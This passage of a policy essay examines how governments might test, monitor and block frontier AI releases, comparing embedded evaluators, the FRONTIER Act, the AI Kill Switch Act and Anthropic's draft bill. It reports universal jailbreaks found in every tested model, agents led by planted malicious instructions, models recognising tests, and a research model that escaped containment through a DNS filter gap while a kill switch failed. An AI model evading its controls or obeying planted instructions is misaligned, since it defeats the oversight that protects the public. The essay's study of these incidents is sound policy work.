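Officials may not know what to do even when a finding is clear. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If any such flaw justified blocking a model, the institute would have had to recommend blocking all of them. But the effort required varied widely. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Knowing how much effort a jailbreak takes is more useful to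 an official than a list of models that failed, although a patient attacker could still spend the seven hours.

Officials also need to compare what an attacker could do with and without the new model. In the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic published such a comparison only after its model had gone offline. A public tester could keep one ready by running the same tasks on each important new model, including open-weight ones. When somebody reported a new bypass, the tester could check within hours whether other models already gave the same help.

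Relying on this comparison alone can hide large cumulative changes. Suppose each new model is 10 percent more useful to attackers than the last, and officials approve each one because the difference is small. After five releases, the newest model is 61 percent more useful to attackers than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), though officials never approved an increase of that size. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the models available in a particular year, would reveal the total increase.

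Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but not how many criminals will use it or how quickly hospitals will repair their systems. To make a decision, an official has to guess at both, and someone has to be accountable for that guess.

### What release controls miss

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company's internal use of a model can create severe risks, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

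OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI had trained a model to work on long tasks and given a limited group of staff access to it. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Internal use was a better test than the existing ones in this case, but only OpenAI was in a position to run it.

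The most serious interruption came after a research model gained limited access to the internet on September 20. It had found a gap in the filter on its environment's domain name system, which translates web names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

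No government is publicly known to have ordered or requested this pause. It lasted 11 days, about as long as the delay the US government obtained for GPT-5.6, but it halted training, which officials have no clear power to do.

OpenAI's incident report was public by late September, so officials could read about the escape while the pause was still under way. It is not publicly known what else the company told the US government, or whether any agency heard sooner. The federal review framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a promise to report such incidents. On September 15, five days before the escape, the House science committee held a briefing on AI loss-of-control incidents with OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face.

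California's law might have required OpenAI to report the escape, but probably too late to matter, because the 15-day deadline would have fallen on October 5, four days after OpenAI resumed training. It's also doubtful that the escape had to be reported. If nobody was hurt, the most likely ground for requiring a report is that the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and finding a gap in a filter may not count as deception. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

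Regular reviews of a whole company would cover more of this than reviews of single releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how they could work. The participating developers gave METR their strongest internal models, whether or not they planned to sell them, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. But the developers took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR could disclose.

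### Open-weight and foreign models

A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It can download the weights, remove the safeguards and repeat the test as often as it likes. METR tested several Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But testers get this level of access only after the developer publishes the weights.

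In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to mislead them. DeepSeek had published the model four months earlier, so the finding could not affect its release, but it was still useful to an agency or bank choosing a model.

Authorities have somewhat more control over a foreign company's hosted service. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download R1's weights from Hugging Face or use another company's hosted copy. Agencies can also ban a foreign model from their own devices, as several American ones did with DeepSeek that year. Such a ban protects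 the agency from the model but doesn't stop an attacker from using it.

These limits make early warning more valuable. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, officials who test the best American model can learn what a downloadable Chinese model may soon do. They can't stop the Chinese model's release, but they can use the time before it to repair systems and warn operators. This may be the best argument for testing American models early, and it applies even if officials have no power to block them.

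### Private assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic started first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work inside the company. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

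A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from EconoTimes, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
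| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams | No company veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
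| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, covering released models only; OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the whole programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

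OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors fall short of what its chief executive promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Talking to staff matters because employees can tell an assessor what it has failed to ask about. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

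METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. But neither they nor legislators who want to base a law on the report's reasoning can check it.

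Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. The access is fairly similar, but a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies to keep inviting it and can't fine anyone or stop a release.

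Private assessors can strengthen public control when their findings reach someone with the power to act. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can halt a release. But the agreement doesn't entitle the state to a copy, and the committee may never explain what it did with the report. At Anthropic, METR's report had a less direct effect. NPR says it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

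The assessors could also weaken public control if officials treat them as a reason not to build their own capacity to assess models. The White House Accord already relies on outside evaluators. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. METR made a similar point about its GPT-5.6 test, noting that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

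A voluntary arrangement is more likely to become binding when the government can tie it to something it already controls, such as budgets or contracts. Liu compares two earlier cases. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and three years later federal agencies had to follow it or risk trouble with their technology budgets. It then spread to companies through government contracts. When the Obama administration published privacy principles in 2012, officials had no similar leverage over private companies, and no member of Congress sponsored a bill to enforce the principles. AI developers do sell to the government, so an agency could ask for an assessor's unredacted report before buying a model, but it would need staff who can tell whether the report is right.

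## Who should be able to block a release, and with what safeguards?

Many critics of the US government's 2026 interventions still want it to be able to block a dangerous AI model. They object to officials using that power in secret, without published criteria or a realistic chance of appeal. Two House bills from July 2026 would write emergency shutdown orders into law, while a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would leave the decision to a judge. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

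### What the different camps want

The Center for American Progress, which calls the current system de facto licensing, wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. These limits would apply whichever law the government relied on, and cover open-weight models too.

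Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted frontier models to face rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they fell short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 10, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department reversed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind Amodei's position, also asks for safeguards to stop officials from misusing the power to block releases.

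The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) prefers voluntary testing without a veto. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, praises Executive Order 14409 for treating AI as a security issue without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. He worries that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later," and that officials could use it to press developers about lawful content or to slow the release of defensive tools.

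In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to punish them has few clear limits. He considers limits on the government equally urgent, because an official who can punish a developer can also influence its model's output.

People in most of these camps could share a complaint from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. In his June post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. *Leviathan Waking*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, recalls that about five weeks before the executive order, Trump's adviser David Sacks had applauded OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available, even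 though he thought it was about as capable as Mythos. A developer could reasonably have concluded that officials favoured broad releases, but by late June they were asking OpenAI to restrict one.

Other groups want stricter control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Center for AI Policy had earlier proposed a full licensing system. Its model bill, which Mowshowitz analysed in *RTFB*, would have created a dedicated agency to sort AI systems by risk, monitor hardware and use emergency powers.

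Some people who fear catastrophe think even licensing would be too little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If China refused, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

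Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he has moved some way towards Lifland's view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slowing the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's November principles, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.

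They disagree most about how long it would take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it would require slowing AI development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no domestic law would be enough. If he is right, a power to block individual releases would do little to reduce the main danger.

### Three proposals compared

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, each with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16.

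| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A judgement that a system can cause, or has caused, catastrophic harm | A detailed case that a large harm is foreseeable and imminent |
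| For how long | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| What appeal | A hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final | Unclear | The department must persuade a judge before any block begins |
| State law | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Unclear | Overrides similar rules and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
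| Status | Referred to House committees in July | Introduced in July | Not a formal bill; Anthropic has promised changes |

### How a FRONTIER order would work

The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as California's law. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private evaluator, which would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also act without an alert.

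The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An order could stop training and internal use as well as release, which would give officials clear power over stages they can barely reach today. Unless the order exempted them, it would also apply to later models trained substantially on the blocked model's answers.

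The procedure has several deadlines:

- The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The secretary must decide within 30 days of that request.
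- The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, unless a final order replaces it sooner.
- A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order became final, a district court in Washington could overturn it if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The court would not decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

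The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A risk can be present for years before it causes any harm, so a secretary could call a model's risk imminent without showing that an attack was likely soon. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but only after a final order had replaced the provisional one.

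In return, developers would get protection against improvised orders. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the new procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The text includes the president and covers any action whose "purpose or effect" is to restrict a model on that ground. This might include an informal request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6, though a company that agreed to a request would be unlikely to sue.

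An administration could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. In June the Commerce Department cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models, and it could argue that this is separate from imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems also rested on other grounds. So the bill would limit one kind of intervention well but leave much of the government's leverage over developers in place.

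### The other two proposals

The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the homeland security secretary could use an order against a system that is capable of causing catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says instead that the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. If so, the secretary could limit a disaster but not prevent it.

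Requiring developers to maintain a working kill switch is useful no matter who controls it, because a legal order has no effect if the developer can't carry it out. OpenAI's own kill switch failed during the September escape.

Anthropic's draft sets a threshold for harm similar to the FRONTIER Act's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge before it could stop anything. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

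The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. But he considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

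An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had been promoting since June, but it doesn't seem to set the same "high standards of safety". Amodei had compared AI with drugs and aircraft, whose makers must show that a product is safe, but under the draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

The proposals would have handled Amazon's report of its Fable 5 bypass differently. The Kill Switch Act would have sent the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, and the result would have depended on how the department interpreted the trigger. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed online while a judge compared Amazon's findings with Anthropic's tests of rival models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have stopped Fable that evening, but only after determining that it posed a present or impending risk of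 mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic's main defence might have failed under the FRONTIER Act. The bill disregards information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model." Kimi K2.7 is itself a foundation model, so showing that it found the same flaws would not have met that test. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a downloadable model is "publicly available," a phrase the bill uses elsewhere in the same definition. The bill's sponsors should settle this question before a secretary and a developer have to argue it at short notice.

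### Whether state laws should survive

The FRONTIER Act would override new state duties on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. Its sponsors name the California and New York laws and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal reporting and verification rules.

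Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reviewed the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping treatment of state laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act offers more in exchange than Anthropic's draft does, because the Commerce Department could update its rules as models change.

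Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It could defeat lawsuits like the one Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco in November. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wanted state rules to survive unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough." *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite it.

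### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, senators were working on a separate text. According to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers, created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state laws. It would also have involved the federal courts, according to Rozen (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

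The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. President Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Disagreements with Anthropic had apparently also put an agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*.

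The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start again. The administration continues to act through agreements with the companies. Newsquawk reports that in early December the administration's AI task force agreed to set an end-of-month deadline for leading laboratories to hire outside safety auditors.

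### Can a fast power also be a fair one?

The argument against discretion is that officials can use it to reward friends and punish critics. A federal judge has found that officials retaliated against Anthropic over its public criticism, although the D.C. Circuit saw the Pentagon's motive differently. The Center for American Progress can easily imagine an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Stout has much the same fear, though his organisation wants far less regulation.

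Written criteria would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the same office that sent Anthropic the June letter. The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. The Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls "the catch". A developer friendly with the administration could also benefit if the government never issued an order against it, and no court would review that inaction.

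The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Customers would notice if a hosted model disappeared, but an order against an unreleased model could begin and end without the public knowing. Requiring the secretary to disclose at least that a provisional order exists, along with the developer's name, would close most of this gap in disclosure without helping an attacker.

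Giving Congress the power to override an order blocking a release would do little to check a determined president. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A better design would make the order expire after several months unless Congress voted to extend it.

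If blocking a release requires a court order, the order might come too late. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but officials would first have to turn a technical finding into evidence a court could use. If the model is hosted, a week's delay allows a week of possible misuse, but the host can still switch the model off afterward. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, an order that arrives even an hour late can be pointless because people may already have downloaded them.

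Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because it lost a product at 90 minutes' notice. But Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company now fears rules "against Anthropic" more than it fears a government that can't enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's draft would give a reckless developer the same protection against a hostile official that it gives a law-abiding developer.

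US surveillance law offers a possible compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the commerce secretary stop a model at once but require the government to justify the order to a judge within a week. The FRONTIER Act already provides for a fast order but not for early court review, so an order as short as the June controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, could end before any judge considered it.

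The cost of a mistake also affects how much evidence officials should need. In the earlier estimate, a new model that raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent would bring in about $18.5 million a day, so a mistaken 45-day order would cost the company roughly $830 million. Assuming the order would prevent the damage, blocking a model that might cause $1 billion in damage would be worth that cost only if the damage were at least 83 percent likely without the order. For damage of $50 billion, a probability under 2 percent would be enough. This calculation leaves out deaths and treats the company's lost sales as a loss to society, which overstates the cost. Still, it suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows, but the FRONTIER Act has one threshold for both cases.

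The same estimate shows why fines alone may not make developers comply. The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day for each violation, which is less than the model would earn in a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day, slightly more than the model would earn. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which would concern executives much more than fines.

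### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Stout thinks frontier models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so a single release may add too little risk to justify its own review. The review could then become a bottleneck that only the richest companies can afford to get through. Small increases in risk add up over several releases, so the concern about cost is more persuasive. A $10 million review would equal about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year.

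Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act requires only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to use private evaluators. Its emergency orders apply to any developer above the computing threshold, which makes sense because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Secret criteria, like those in the current framework, probably protect incumbents more than testing costs do.

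Stout cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993, and it would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies held spare keys. Using it was formally voluntary, but the government promoted it through its own purchases and export rules. Clipper is a good precedent for a voluntary scheme backed by official pressure. It is weaker evidence that such schemes protect incumbents, because most of the industry opposed the chip and few customers wanted it.

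### What if nobody can block a release?

If no public body can block a release, the decision rests with the developer, which earns money by releasing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, so Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because he faces the same commercial pressure as his rivals.

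Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that developers also lose money when their products cause harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. This incentive works reasonably well for ordinary failures but badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and the victims may never have been its customers. A government power to block releases could help even if officials rarely used it, by making it easier for a cautious executive to argue for waiting.

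### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Amodei's comparisons with drugs and aircraft, and Anthropic's with resident bank examiners, each fit part of the problem. AI models differ from most regulated products because people can copy them, developers change them often, and there is no settled test of whether they are safe.

| Model of regulation | A product people can copy | A product that changes often | No settled safety test |
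|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Poor fit for open weights, which need no factory | Poor fit, because an approved drug stays the same | Poor fit, because trials measure agreed outcomes |
| Aircraft certification | Fits hosted models, which officials can "ground" | Good fit, because the rules separate minor from major changes | Poor fit, because engineers agree on most safety margins |
| Resident bank examiners | Partial fit, because examiners could check how a company guards its weights | Good fit, because examiners watch the company continuously | Partial fit, because examiners use judgement as well as agreed ratios |

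A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the same rule applied to AI, officials wouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, but developers would need to know what to prove. Trials of a blood-pressure drug measure blood pressure, strokes and side effects in patients, but no equally authoritative trial can show that a model won't help someone build a weapon. The US drug regulator also usually aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, far longer than any one model led the field in early 2026.

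Drug law offers a better precedent for emergencies. The US health secretary can suspend an approved drug without first holding a full hearing if the drug poses an imminent hazard. In 1977, the department suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. An order suspending an AI model could likewise give hospitals and other essential users time to switch when the danger comes mainly from the general public's access.

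Aircraft certification handles changes better. A manufacturer needs further approval for major changes to an approved design, while small changes go through a simpler process. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction by asking the Commerce Department to define a "substantial modification" to a model. Defining the term will be hard, because a small amount of retraining can remove a safeguard, while a large amount may change little that matters for safety.

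The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. US regulators had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes killed 346 people before the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months, starting in March 2019. Regulators could enforce the grounding because they knew where the planes were, as they would with hosted models but not with downloaded weights.

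Resident bank examiners come closest to the kind of oversight frontier AI developers need, because they look at how a whole institution manages risk. An examiner inside an AI company could also follow training and internal use. But regular access doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but they failed to make the bank fix them before customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

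Banking law also deals with the conflict between speed and fairness. A US bank regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend or cancel it. The FRONTIER Act also gives an AI developer ten days, but the developer requests a hearing from the department that issued the order.
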